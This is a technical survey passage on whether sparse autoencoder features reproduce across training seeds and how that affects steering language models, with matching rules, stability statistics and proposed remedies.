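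Safety behaviour can also vary with the seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares sets of five fine-tunes that differ only in their seed. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase was less reproducible. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a Llama model with about a billion weights ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

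*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar pattern for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those in people. Across three runs with the same instruction data but different seeds, some biases were close to zero in one run and much stronger in another. Accuracy on MMLU varied slightly less. Averaging over the seeds gave a more reliable estimate of a model's biases, but a developer releases the model from only one run.

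The random seed can affect whether emergent misalignment appears. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models became broadly misaligned consistently across seeds. If one fine-tuned model passes a safety test, that is therefore weak evidence that the next one will, even if the data and settings are the same.

### What steering avoids and what it shares

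Steering with a saved SAE doesn't need a new training run for each behaviour. A developer who wants ten behaviours can use ten directions from the same file, while fine-tuning ten adapters takes ten runs, any of which could turn out badly. A saved direction also stays the same, whereas retraining an adapter may change its untested behaviour.

A saved adapter also stays the same. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) describes LoRA runs without a fixed seed, so nobody can repeat the training exactly, but the released adapters are enough to reproduce every reported analysis. A bad SAE can spoil all ten behaviours because they all rely on it, and replacing it costs about $36 at the prices assumed earlier. A bad adapter spoils only one behaviour and costs about 67 cents to replace.

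Steering doesn't remove rounding errors, because the steered model still runs on the same GPUs. Adding a fixed direction to its activations doesn't prevent near-ties between tokens either. Methods that act only when a feature is active may be slightly more sensitive to these errors, because an error could push a feature across its threshold. If the model samples tokens at random according to their probabilities, as most chat systems do, its answers will also vary between requests, whether the developer steered or retrained it.

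Changing the base model can make either an SAE or an adapter less effective. Many steering methods also use a hosted model during setup to label features or rate steered answers. If the provider updates that hosted model, a developer who repeats the selection could get a different feature or strength, even with the same SAE.

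## How far features differ from one training run to the next

If a developer trains an SAE again and changes only the seed, only some of the new features will closely match the old ones. Published estimates of the share that match range from under 2% to more than 90%. The studies use different SAEs and different rules for deciding when two features are the same, and changing the rule alone can greatly change the estimate.

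### Matching the features of two SAEs

Since a feature's position in one dictionary means nothing in another, researchers compare directions, using cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The usual threshold for a match is 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. Two directions are very unlikely to be this similar by chance, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. For activations of 512 numbers, their average similarity, ignoring the sign, is about 0.035 (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*). Matching directions can still differ considerably. If two only just pass the threshold, steering with a strength of 10 along one pushes the activation 7 units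 along the other and about 7 units at right angles to it.

Some evidence supports the 0.7 threshold. EleutherAI, a research group, chose it in a blog post because it excludes over 99% of the features whose encoder rows and decoder directions match different partners. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found the same threshold by adding features from a wide GPT-2 SAE to a narrower one. Features with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the narrow SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, while closer ones tended to make it worse by representing the same thing twice. But they used a threshold of 0.4 for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, so 0.7 doesn't suit every model.

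The simplest matching rule pairs each feature in the first SAE with the closest one in the second, so several features can have the same match. The Hungarian algorithm prevents this by matching features one to one, choosing the set of pairs with the highest total similarity. The algorithm is slow for wide dictionaries. EleutherAI needed eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory to match two SAEs with 131,000 features each.

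Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use a stricter rule. They run the algorithm once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder directions, and count a feature as shared only if it gets the same partner both times and both similarities are at least 0.7.

Suppose SAEs A and B have three features each. Every cell in the table gives the similarity of the decoder directions, followed by that of the encoder rows:

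| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 / 0.60 | 0.40 / 0.30 | 0.10 / 0.50 |
| A3 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 0.55 | 0.75 / 0.40 |

The same two SAEs share 100%, 67% or 33% of their features, depending on the matching rule. By the simplest rule, applied to the decoder directions, all three features of A have a match, although A1 and A2 both match B1. One-to-one matching pairs A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3, for a total similarity of 2.10, compared with at most 1.65 if A2 were paired with B1. The similarity between A2 and B2 is only 0.40, so two of the three features match. On the encoder rows, the best pairs are A1–B1, A2–B3 and A3–B2. Because A3 has a different partner there, only A1 is shared under the strict rule.

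In real SAEs, requiring one-to-one pairs seems to matter little. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same share of matched features when they used the closest feature instead. Requiring the encoder to match can matter a great deal. In SAEs that Jedryszek and Crook trained on images of handwritten digits, 48% of features had a close decoder match in another run, but only 1.7% passed the strict rule. For their standard TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the figures were under 10% and under 2%.

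For steering by addition, a decoder match is enough, but clamping also needs the encoder rows to match.

### The 30% result

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They worked mainly with the output of a feedforward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. On Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 features shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30%. EleutherAI's earlier post on the same project put the Pythia figure at 53%.

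The similarities between features from different runs fall into a high group and a low group, which means many features either have a clear counterpart or clearly lack one. When EleutherAI dropped the similarity threshold and required only that a feature's encoder and decoder both match the same feature in the other run, more than 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE still failed.

The share of features without a match falls only slowly as more SAEs are trained. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. The curve that best fits this share levels off above zero, which suggests that some features would have no match however many SAEs were trained, though nine runs are few to extrapolate from.

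Some of the unmatched features look meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could tell with 86.5% accuracy which passages activated it. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and a vague description about single characters inside words. Features that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average, but a developer who had built something using the citation feature would have been very unlikely to find it again in the second SAE.

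Wider SAEs and those with a higher k shared a smaller proportion of their features, while longer training raised the proportion. The Llama SAE was wider and trained on a larger model, so either or both of these differences could have lowered its overlap to 30%. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of narrower ReLU SAEs had found more than 90% of features in common.

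Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Comparing those SAEs may therefore make features look more reproducible than they are. Many of the steering experiments on Gemma 2 used this collection, so they don't show how the results would differ with another seed.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Comparing two SAEs shows what share of their features match, but little about any single feature. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64, again changing only the starting weights. They took one SAE as a reference and counted, for each of its features, how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. A feature's reappearance rate is this count divided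 by 95, so a feature with a match in 57 of the other runs has a rate of 0.6.

On average, features reappeared in about 75% of runs. Roughly 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The remaining 38% must have reappeared in around 60% of runs on average to give the overall figure. For the same layer and width, the paper's comparison across models lists 45% of features as stable and 8% as unstable.

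A developer who steers ten behaviours with ten features would want all ten to reappear after retraining the SAE. If each feature reappears independently of the others, the chance of this is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, for randomly chosen features and at least 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, for stable ones. Which features the developer uses therefore matters more than the average rate at which features reappear.

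The stable share also depends on the SAE's design:

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |

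In the table, the designs that reconstruct activations best are the least stable. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found the opposite on Pythia-160M in *Position*, a paper arguing that researchers should prioritize consistent features. Their TopK and BatchTopK SAEs were more consistent between runs than their ReLU SAE. They averaged over the whole dictionary, and the ReLU SAE had many rarely active features that matched poorly between runs. That may explain part of the conflict, but the effect of the design is still less certain than the table suggests.

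Width had no consistent effect in Gerasimov and colleagues' broader tests. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 features raised the share of unstable features from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, but lowered it from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2. On Gemma 2 2B, the most familiar model in steering research, at most about 4% of features were unstable at any layer or width they tested, and between 48% and 68% were stable.

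### What the unstable features do

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features were active on about 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compare their importance fairly, they switched off four unstable features for every stable one, which removed about 1.6 times as much activity (4 × 0.18% against 0.44%). Even so, switching off the unstable features barely changed the reconstruction, or the model's predictions when the altered reconstruction replaced its own activations. Switching off the stable features damaged both much more.

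Stable and unstable features also have different kinds of description. Among features with reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. Typical unstable features responded to words starting with "Tor" or "Tro", and typical stable ones responded to the phrase "so as to" or to words about peace and calm. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy on a balanced set of 100.

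This is good for steering, since few developers want a model to favour words that begin with "Tro". Song and colleagues saw a similar pattern on Pythia-160M, where the rarest features had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners in another run and the most frequent ones averaged 0.96. But frequency alone doesn't reliably predict whether a feature will appear in another run. Paulo and Belrose found a good number of unmatched features that were active more often than features present in every run.

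A feature can have an accurate description even if it reflects nothing the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Many of the resulting features still got accurate descriptions, probably because a feature can respond to particular tokens even in an untrained model. But the share of features that were stable across training runs fell sharply. Training a second SAE can therefore expose a problem that reading the descriptions would miss.

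### Why 30% and 0.75 are not comparable

An average reappearance rate of 0.75 means that a typical second run contains a match for 75% of the reference SAE's features, so it looks like a direct rival to Paulo and Belrose's 30%. But the two figures come from different matching rules and from very different SAEs:

| Source | Model and width | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both at least 0.7 | 30% |
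| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | Same rule | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Any decoder direction at 0.7 or more | 75% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M, 16,384 | Any decoder direction above 0.7, ignoring sign | Under 10% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 | Average decoder similarity of one-to-one pairs | 0.80 |

Gerasimov and colleagues found that one-to-one matching would have selected almost the same features, so this part of the rule explains little of the gap. The encoder requirement could explain much more, but nobody has applied both rules to both sets of SAEs. The Llama SAE is also eight times as wide and reads a feedforward block rather than the residual stream. The low figures for Pythia-70M come from the looser kind of rule, so the choice of SAE must matter too.

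Song and colleagues' 0.80 is the average similarity between paired features, not the share of features that match. An average of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a similarity of 0.80, in which case all the features match, or that two-thirds of the pairs are identical and the rest sit at 0.40. Their breakdown is closer to the second case, with 83% of pairs above 0.58 and a long tail below. They also selected the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 shows what a careful developer can reach, not what to expect from an ordinary run. Because they ignore the sign, a direction and its exact opposite would count as a perfect match, although steering along one would undo the other.

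Paired features with higher similarity also seem to be closer in meaning. Song and colleagues asked a language model to rate from 1 to 10 how alike the descriptions of paired features were. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those below 0.12 averaged 1.7.

### The same plane, different axes

Two SAEs can reconstruct the same activations equally well even if none of their features match. For example, if a group of activations always lies on a clock face in activation space, one run might learn three features that point from the centre towards 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, while another learns three that point towards 2, 6 and 10. Either set can reach any point on the face with at most two active features, so both reconstruct these activations perfectly. But each direction in one set is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the other, a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so a matching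 rule with a threshold of 0.7 would find no matches between the two runs.

Neither run has lost anything, because one set of directions can be built from the other:

d_2 = d_12 + d_4

A developer who previously steered towards 2 o'clock can get the same effect from the first SAE by adding its 12 and 4 o'clock directions in equal amounts. However, the developer may not be able to tell from the two features' labels that this is the right combination. Steering with the 12 o'clock feature alone at a strength of 10 would push the activation only 5 units in the wanted direction and 8.7 units sideways.

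Gerasimov and colleagues argue that this causes much of the variation between seeds. To test whether it could, they created 100 artificial concepts in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 pointing in unrelated directions and 20 lying in a single plane. Each artificial activation was a sum of eight concepts. SAEs trained from different seeds found the 80 nearly every time, but features for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. The runs still agreed on the plane itself much more than expected by chance.

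The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. The directions that best summarised the unstable features of one run summarised those of other runs nearly as well. But by a standard measure of how many independent directions a set of vectors uses, the unstable features occupied about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable features. That is still far more than the two dimensions of a plane, and some agreement between runs is unavoidable when each run's region takes up more than half the space. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown this to be the cause of every unstable feature.

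A theorem that Song and colleagues adapt from earlier mathematics helps explain where the ambiguity can arise. Suppose that every activation is an exact sum of at most k features, and that two different combinations of k features never give the same result. Then any two dictionaries that perfectly fit a rich enough set of activations must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their features. The clock face breaks the second condition when k = 2, because adding the 12 and 4 o'clock directions gives the same result as going backwards along the 8 o'clock direction. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that dictionaries will match where many features lie in a few dimensions.

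The guarantee also requires a lot of data. For Song and colleagues' small artificial test, with 16 concepts and three active at a time, the formula requires 940,800 examples. They used 50,000, and the TopK SAE still recovered the concepts with an average similarity of 0.97, so good agreement can take much less data than the guarantee requires.

Two training runs can also disagree when an SAE has more features than it needs, even if neither run has missed a concept. When Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 features to represent 80 artificial concepts, the best-matching features had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true concepts, but two runs had a similarity of only 0.77 to each other. Several features could fit the same concept, and each run ended up with a different selection.

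Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give a reason to expect such ambiguity in real models. Many concepts vary continuously, and models seem to arrange them along curves or surfaces. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week form a loop, and temperatures and ages also form smooth shapes. An SAE can cover a loop with a few features, each responding to one stretch of it. The data don't determine where each stretch should begin and end, so training runs with different seeds can divide the loop at different places and do equally well.

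If that is right, a single feature works poorly for steering along such a concept, because adding a straight direction takes the activation off the curve. Bhalla and colleagues changed the model's predictions smoothly by moving from the average activation for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday, a method that requires no SAE.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the variation to the loss having many separate low points, with the starting weights determining which one a run settles in. Their explanation fits the clock face example, where the two sets of axes are two equally low points, but it doesn't explain why the low points have so little in common. Paulo and Belrose note that one might have expected more overlap.

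### Whether there is one right dictionary

Leask and colleagues argue that SAEs don't find the canonical units of a model's computation, as many researchers hoped they would. By canonical they mean unique, complete and atomic, so that the units can't be split further. Their evidence comes from changing the SAE's width rather than its seed.

To test completeness, they compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features. In the wider SAE, 657 features had no close match in the narrower one. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the narrower SAE had a similarity of about 0.3. The narrower SAE also reconstructed activations noticeably worse on text where the missing features were active, so it was missing information and not just representing it more coarsely.

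Widening an SAE's dictionary doesn't lead to atomic units, because training rewards the SAE for using few features at a time. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a narrow SAE can learn six features and use two of them for a blue square. A wide SAE can learn all nine combinations and use only one, which is sparser but adds no information. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts including science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the parts leave much about the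 features unexplained.

Even if every seed produced the same dictionary at a given width, a run at another width would produce a different one. Leask and colleagues conclude that developers should try several widths and keep whichever suits the task, and they name steering as one such task.

Paulo and Belrose draw a similar conclusion from the differences between seeds. They describe an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, one of several workable ways to divide them up. On this view, a developer who finds a feature that steers well has no reason to worry that another run would have divided the activations differently.

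Song and colleagues object that a decomposition is much more useful if it stays the same from run to run. When features change, someone has to label and check them again after every run, and other researchers can't tell whether a published finding reflects the model or one particular seed. They also point out that anyone who steers with a feature assumes it is a definite thing. Their results show that runs can agree closely, at least on a small model with well-chosen settings. But these results don't answer Leask and colleagues, since autoencoders of one width can agree across runs and still disagree with those of another width.

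A third view is that the individual features matter less than the space they form together. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared SAEs from different language models. They paired features that were active on the same tokens, then measured how similarly the paired features were arranged in the two spaces, allowing for rotation. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.70, while random pairs scored 0.009.

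That result is striking for two different models, but it covers only a minority of features. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces and pairs with no top tokens in common, which typically left about 20% of them. A second measure, based on the distances between features, gave only 0.195 for the same two layers. Their comparison of seeds was also mixed, with two SAEs on a tiny one-layer model scoring 0.94 but two on Pythia-70M averaging 0.376 at matching layers. Lan and colleagues suspect that the Pythia SAEs did poorly because they were trained on only 100 million tokens.

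A shared space would help a developer who still has the old direction and wants to use it in a different model, because a suitable rotation could translate it. A developer who has only retrained the SAE on the same model can keep using the old direction without translating it. If the old SAE is gone, there is nothing to match or translate, so the developer has to search the new dictionary for a feature, or a combination of features, that produces the same behaviour. None of these similarity scores directly measures whether one exists.

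## What makes features more reproducible, and whether steering improves with them

An SAE can reconstruct activations well long before its features become reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. With 5 million, the reconstruction was only slightly worse than the reference, and with 25 or 50 million it was very close. The features needed much more data:

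| Training activations | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, strict match | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% | 83.5% | 28.9% |

"Strict match" is Paulo and Belrose's rule, and "same partner" is that rule without the 0.7 threshold. On its own, having the same partner is weak evidence that two features respond to the same things. One feature from a ReLU autoencoder trained on 5 million activations responded to medical topics, especially cancer, while its partner in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code.

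Making features more reproducible therefore makes training more expensive. At the speed and price of the 12-hour example, training on 5 million tokens would take about three minutes and cost 14 cents, while 500 million would take nearly five hours and cost $14. A developer who uses a 14-cent SAE to make steering cheaper than retraining can't count on finding the same features again.

The table may even overstate the match for the smaller runs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matching features occupy the same position in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). This would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights, and a new seed would probably lower the match. They also don't compare two 500-million-token runs, so the highest achievable match is unknown. It is also unclear whether data alone explains the trend. Ghosh and colleagues say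 they kept the number of training steps fixed, but also that they used each activation once, in batches of 2,048. Five million activations fill about 2,400 such batches and 500 million about 244,000, so the smaller runs may also have trained for fewer steps.

Training time itself seems to matter. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a tiny model that does arithmetic with remainders. Reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. The average similarity between a feature and its nearest match levelled off at 0.73, compared with about 0.30 for random dictionaries. Restarting dead features, a common training trick, pushed the similarity to 0.888 by the tenth pass, but it then fell below the level of ordinary training. A developer who checked agreement only once, early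 on, could therefore underestimate the final agreement under ordinary training or overestimate it with restarts.

Longer training has limits too. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs on 10 billion tokens instead of 1 billion, the share of unstable features fell only from about 10% to 8%, where it seemed to level off. Ten times the training would raise the price of the 12-hour example from $36 to about $360. A proof by Ghosh and colleagues suggests why more data may not be enough. It guarantees that a smaller run and a larger one will converge on the same features only if training finds the best dictionary and there is just one. Where several sets of directions fit equally well, as on the clock face, extra data doesn't determine which set training finds.

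### Pooling features from several runs

Another approach is to train several SAEs and keep the features they have in common. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the features of several GPT-2 SAEs, removed near-duplicates and counted how many of the SAEs contained each remaining feature. They initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 most common features and trained it on about 2 million more tokens. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. A modest number of source SAEs was enough to make most of its features stable.

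The main drawback is the extra training runs. With shared activations, ten SAEs like the one in the 12-hour example would take about 63 GPU-hours and cost $190. Four would take 29 hours and cost $87. The pooled SAE also did slightly worse than an ordinary SAE on two tests that switch features off to change what a classifier detects (0.258 against 0.269, and 0.090 against 0.107), but its features were easier to describe.

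The final training undid some of the gain in stability because some features drifted towards directions that reappear less often. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that the less stable directions help with reconstruction. A pool of common features may therefore leave out useful ones, which is most likely to affect a developer who wants a rare concept.

### Anchoring features to the data

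Training can restrict where feature directions may point, as an alternative to selecting features afterwards. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) required each decoder direction to be a weighted average of points taken from the data, plus a small correction. There were too many activations to use them all, so they used the centres of 32,000 clusters of activations. On DINOv2, a model that processes images, the average similarity between paired features rose from 0.542 for TopK SAEs to 0.927, and reconstruction was almost unchanged.

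The method adds a clustering step and a mixing weight for each pair of feature and cluster centre. An SAE with 131,072 features and 32,000 centres would have 4.2 billion mixing weights. For 4,096-dimensional activations, that is about eight times the number of weights in an ordinary decoder with the same number of features.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the improvement comes from the starting point instead. Every archetypal run began with the same cluster centres as its decoder directions, so the dictionaries were identical before training started. When Brzozowski and Chung gave ordinary TopK SAEs the same starting directions, they agreed more closely than the archetypal ones did. The table gives the average cosine distance between paired features (0 means identical directions) and the variance explained:

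| Training method | DINOv2, distance | DINOv2, variance explained | Pythia-160M, distance | Pythia-160M, variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

Brzozowski and Chung also started archetypal SAEs from random mixtures of the centres. After 50 million tokens on Pythia-160M, the average distance from a feature to the nearest one in the other run was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs, so the restriction slowed convergence in that test. They used one layer of one language model and one class of images, and did not search for better settings. However, Gerasimov and colleagues also failed to get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text.

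When training runs start from the same cluster centres, agreement between them is no evidence that their features reflect the language model, which is what Brzozowski and Chung care about. That agreement may be enough for a developer who only wants last month's steering direction back, but a developer who kept the cluster centres could have kept the SAE instead. A shared start is more useful when the training data or the model has changed slightly and the developer wants the new dictionary to stay close to the old one.

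### Constraining the weights

Part of the freedom that lets seeds diverge comes from the encoder and decoder being separate. The same two researchers, Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, link them by requiring that, for every feature,

w_f · d_f = 1

The feature steered in the earlier worked example meets this condition, since its encoder row and decoder direction are both (0, 0.6, 0.8) and their dot product is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. An encoder row of (0.5, 0.6, 0.8) would also meet it, so the condition is looser than requiring the two to be identical, which harmed reconstruction in the paper's tests.

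The rule also makes clamping more consistent. Clamping an active feature from 2 to 5 adds 3d_f to the activation, which changes the encoder's output for that feature by 3 × (w_f · d_f). The output rises to the intended 5 if w_f · d_f is 1, but only to 3.5 if that product is 0.5.

On Gemma 2 2B, aligned TopK SAEs with about 65,000 features agreed more between seeds than standard ones throughout training. Alignment almost eliminated dead features and added no new setting to tune. One run on 50 million tokens took about 13 minutes on an H100. This looks like the remedy that needs the least compute, since an alternative that trains two SAEs side by side and rewards agreement between them doubles the training compute. Brzozowski and Chung tested their SAEs by switching features off to remove a misleading cue from a classifier, not by steering text. Aligned SAEs did better in this test at every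 L0 on Pythia-160M, but only above an L0 of about 110 on Gemma.

A still simpler constraint is to penalise large weights. Jedryszek and Crook added an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

W_enc contains all the encoder weights, and W_dec contains all the decoder weights. Because the decoder directions had a fixed length, the penalty could only shrink the encoder rows. If a feature contributes too little to the reconstruction, its encoder row shrinks until the feature no longer activates.

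### Stability and steering in the same SAEs

Jedryszek and Crook also tested steering, so their experiment is the most direct evidence on whether reproducible features steer better. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-70M, using three seeds. They then steered with 300 live features from an SAE with the penalty and 300 from one without it. GPT-5.1 compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and rated it from 1 to 5, where 3 meant both were equally related to the feature's concept and 4 or 5 counted as a success.

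| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Live features strictly shared between seeds | under 2% | about 35% |
| Live features in the SAE used for steering | 16,384 | 1,699 |
| Sampled features with a usable description | 300 of 300 | 185 of 300 |
| Successful steering attempts | 57 of 900 (6.3%) | 72 of 555 (13.0%) |

The number of shared features rose less than the percentage did, because the penalty left about 90% of the dictionary dead. Two per cent of the ordinary SAE's 16,384 features is 328, and 35% of the penalised SAE's 1,699 live features is about 595. So the penalised SAE had perhaps twice as many shared features, or somewhat more, rather than 17 times as many.

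The steering result depends on how one treats the 115 features that had no usable description, which Jedryszek and Crook left out. Excluding them is reasonable for a developer who chooses features by their labels, but the missing attempts should be counted if the question is whether live features in general steer better. Counting them all as failures gives 72 successes out of 900, or 8.0%, and the difference from 6.3% could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.17). Some of those attempts might have worked, so the true figure could be higher.

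Among the described features, the improvement is probably not just noise. The three attempts per feature aren't independent, but even if they always succeeded or failed together, a difference this large would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.015). This calculation accounts only for variation in which features were chosen. The steering samples came from one SAE of each kind, so they don't show how much the success rate varies between seeds.

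A developer looking for a particular concept might still prefer the ordinary SAE. If the samples are representative, it has the equivalent of about 1,000 features that steer successfully, while the penalised SAE has about 140. Many of the 1,000 may be near-duplicates, but the penalised SAE's smaller dictionary must cover fewer concepts.

It's also unclear that reproducibility caused the improvement. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from ending up with a dictionary of a suitable size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn similar ones, but they did not train one for comparison. They tested steering only at k = 40, where the penalty had not made the remaining directions more distinct from one another, so they attribute the improvement to the loss of weak and redundant features. They also did not report whether the shared features steered better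 than the unshared ones in the same SAE, which would address the question more directly and need no further training.

### Whether unstable features matter for steering

A developer can probably ignore much of the instability. The unstable features in GPT-2 had little effect on its predictions, and many respond only to fragments of words. Ghosh and colleagues ran a test called targeted probe perturbation, which switches off the features related to one category and checks that a classifier's results for other categories stay the same. The scores hardly changed between SAEs trained on 5 million and 500 million activations, even though few of their BatchTopK features matched. Different dictionaries can apparently do the same job if someone selects features afresh from each. However, this isn't true of every task. Results on a test of removing dangerous knowledge varied widely with the amount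 of data and the SAE's design.

Using several features at once may also help. *CircuitSteer* (2026) describes a method that averages the decoder directions of many features in Gemma 2 2B. When the examples used to select the features changed, the sets of connections between features overlapped by only 58% to 77%, but the resulting steering directions had an average similarity of 0.90 to 0.97. The reduction in toxic text was steady, at 0.175 with a standard deviation of 0.011. The test covered two draws of examples and kept the same SAEs, so it shows that averaging can keep steering stable when different features are chosen, but not necessarily when the dictionary changes.

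A feature that has little effect when switched off could still have a large effect when amplified. Unstable features are rarely active, so removing one leaves nearly all text unchanged, whereas steering by addition applies the feature's direction to every token. A legal publisher's product might depend on the Supreme Court citation feature that Paulo and Belrose found in only one of two SAEs. Its absence would then matter even if unstable features have little effect on average.

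Even a matched feature may not have the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature's contribution, then separately removed the contribution of its match in an SAE trained from another seed, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if

‖second change − first change‖² ≤ 0.25 × ‖first change‖²

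with both sides summed over 500 images. Across three combinations of model, layer and dictionary width, between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random decoder directions.

Li also compared what the two features add at the layer being edited, where the error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the similarity of the decoder directions, ρ is the similarity of the features' activity across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall activity. For given c and ρ, the lowest possible error is 1 − (cρ)², which occurs when r = cρ. A pair with a decoder similarity of 0.7 therefore has an error of at least 0.51, twice the limit. Predictions made by comparing this error with the limit were wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs.

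Steering by addition doesn't depend on the features' activity, so the formula is simpler. When two directions are added with the same strength, their pushes differ by 2 − 2c, where c is the similarity between the directions. Meeting the same limit requires a similarity of at least 0.875, so the usual threshold of 0.7 is much too loose for a developer who needs nearly the same push.

These figures may not carry over to language models. Li trained the SAEs on only 4,000 images, or about a million tokens, and used each token roughly 80 to 100 times. More varied data would probably have produced closer matches. Li also removed features instead of amplifying them. The test is also stricter than some developers need, because two directions can produce the same behaviour without changing the model's output in the same way.

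### Uneven results across prompts

A saved direction can be reproduced exactly, but its effect varies between prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) studied plain difference directions for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using questions with two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. A related paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), reports that steering pushed the model the wrong way on between 3% and 50% of questions, depending on the behaviour, though the average effect across behaviours was positive.

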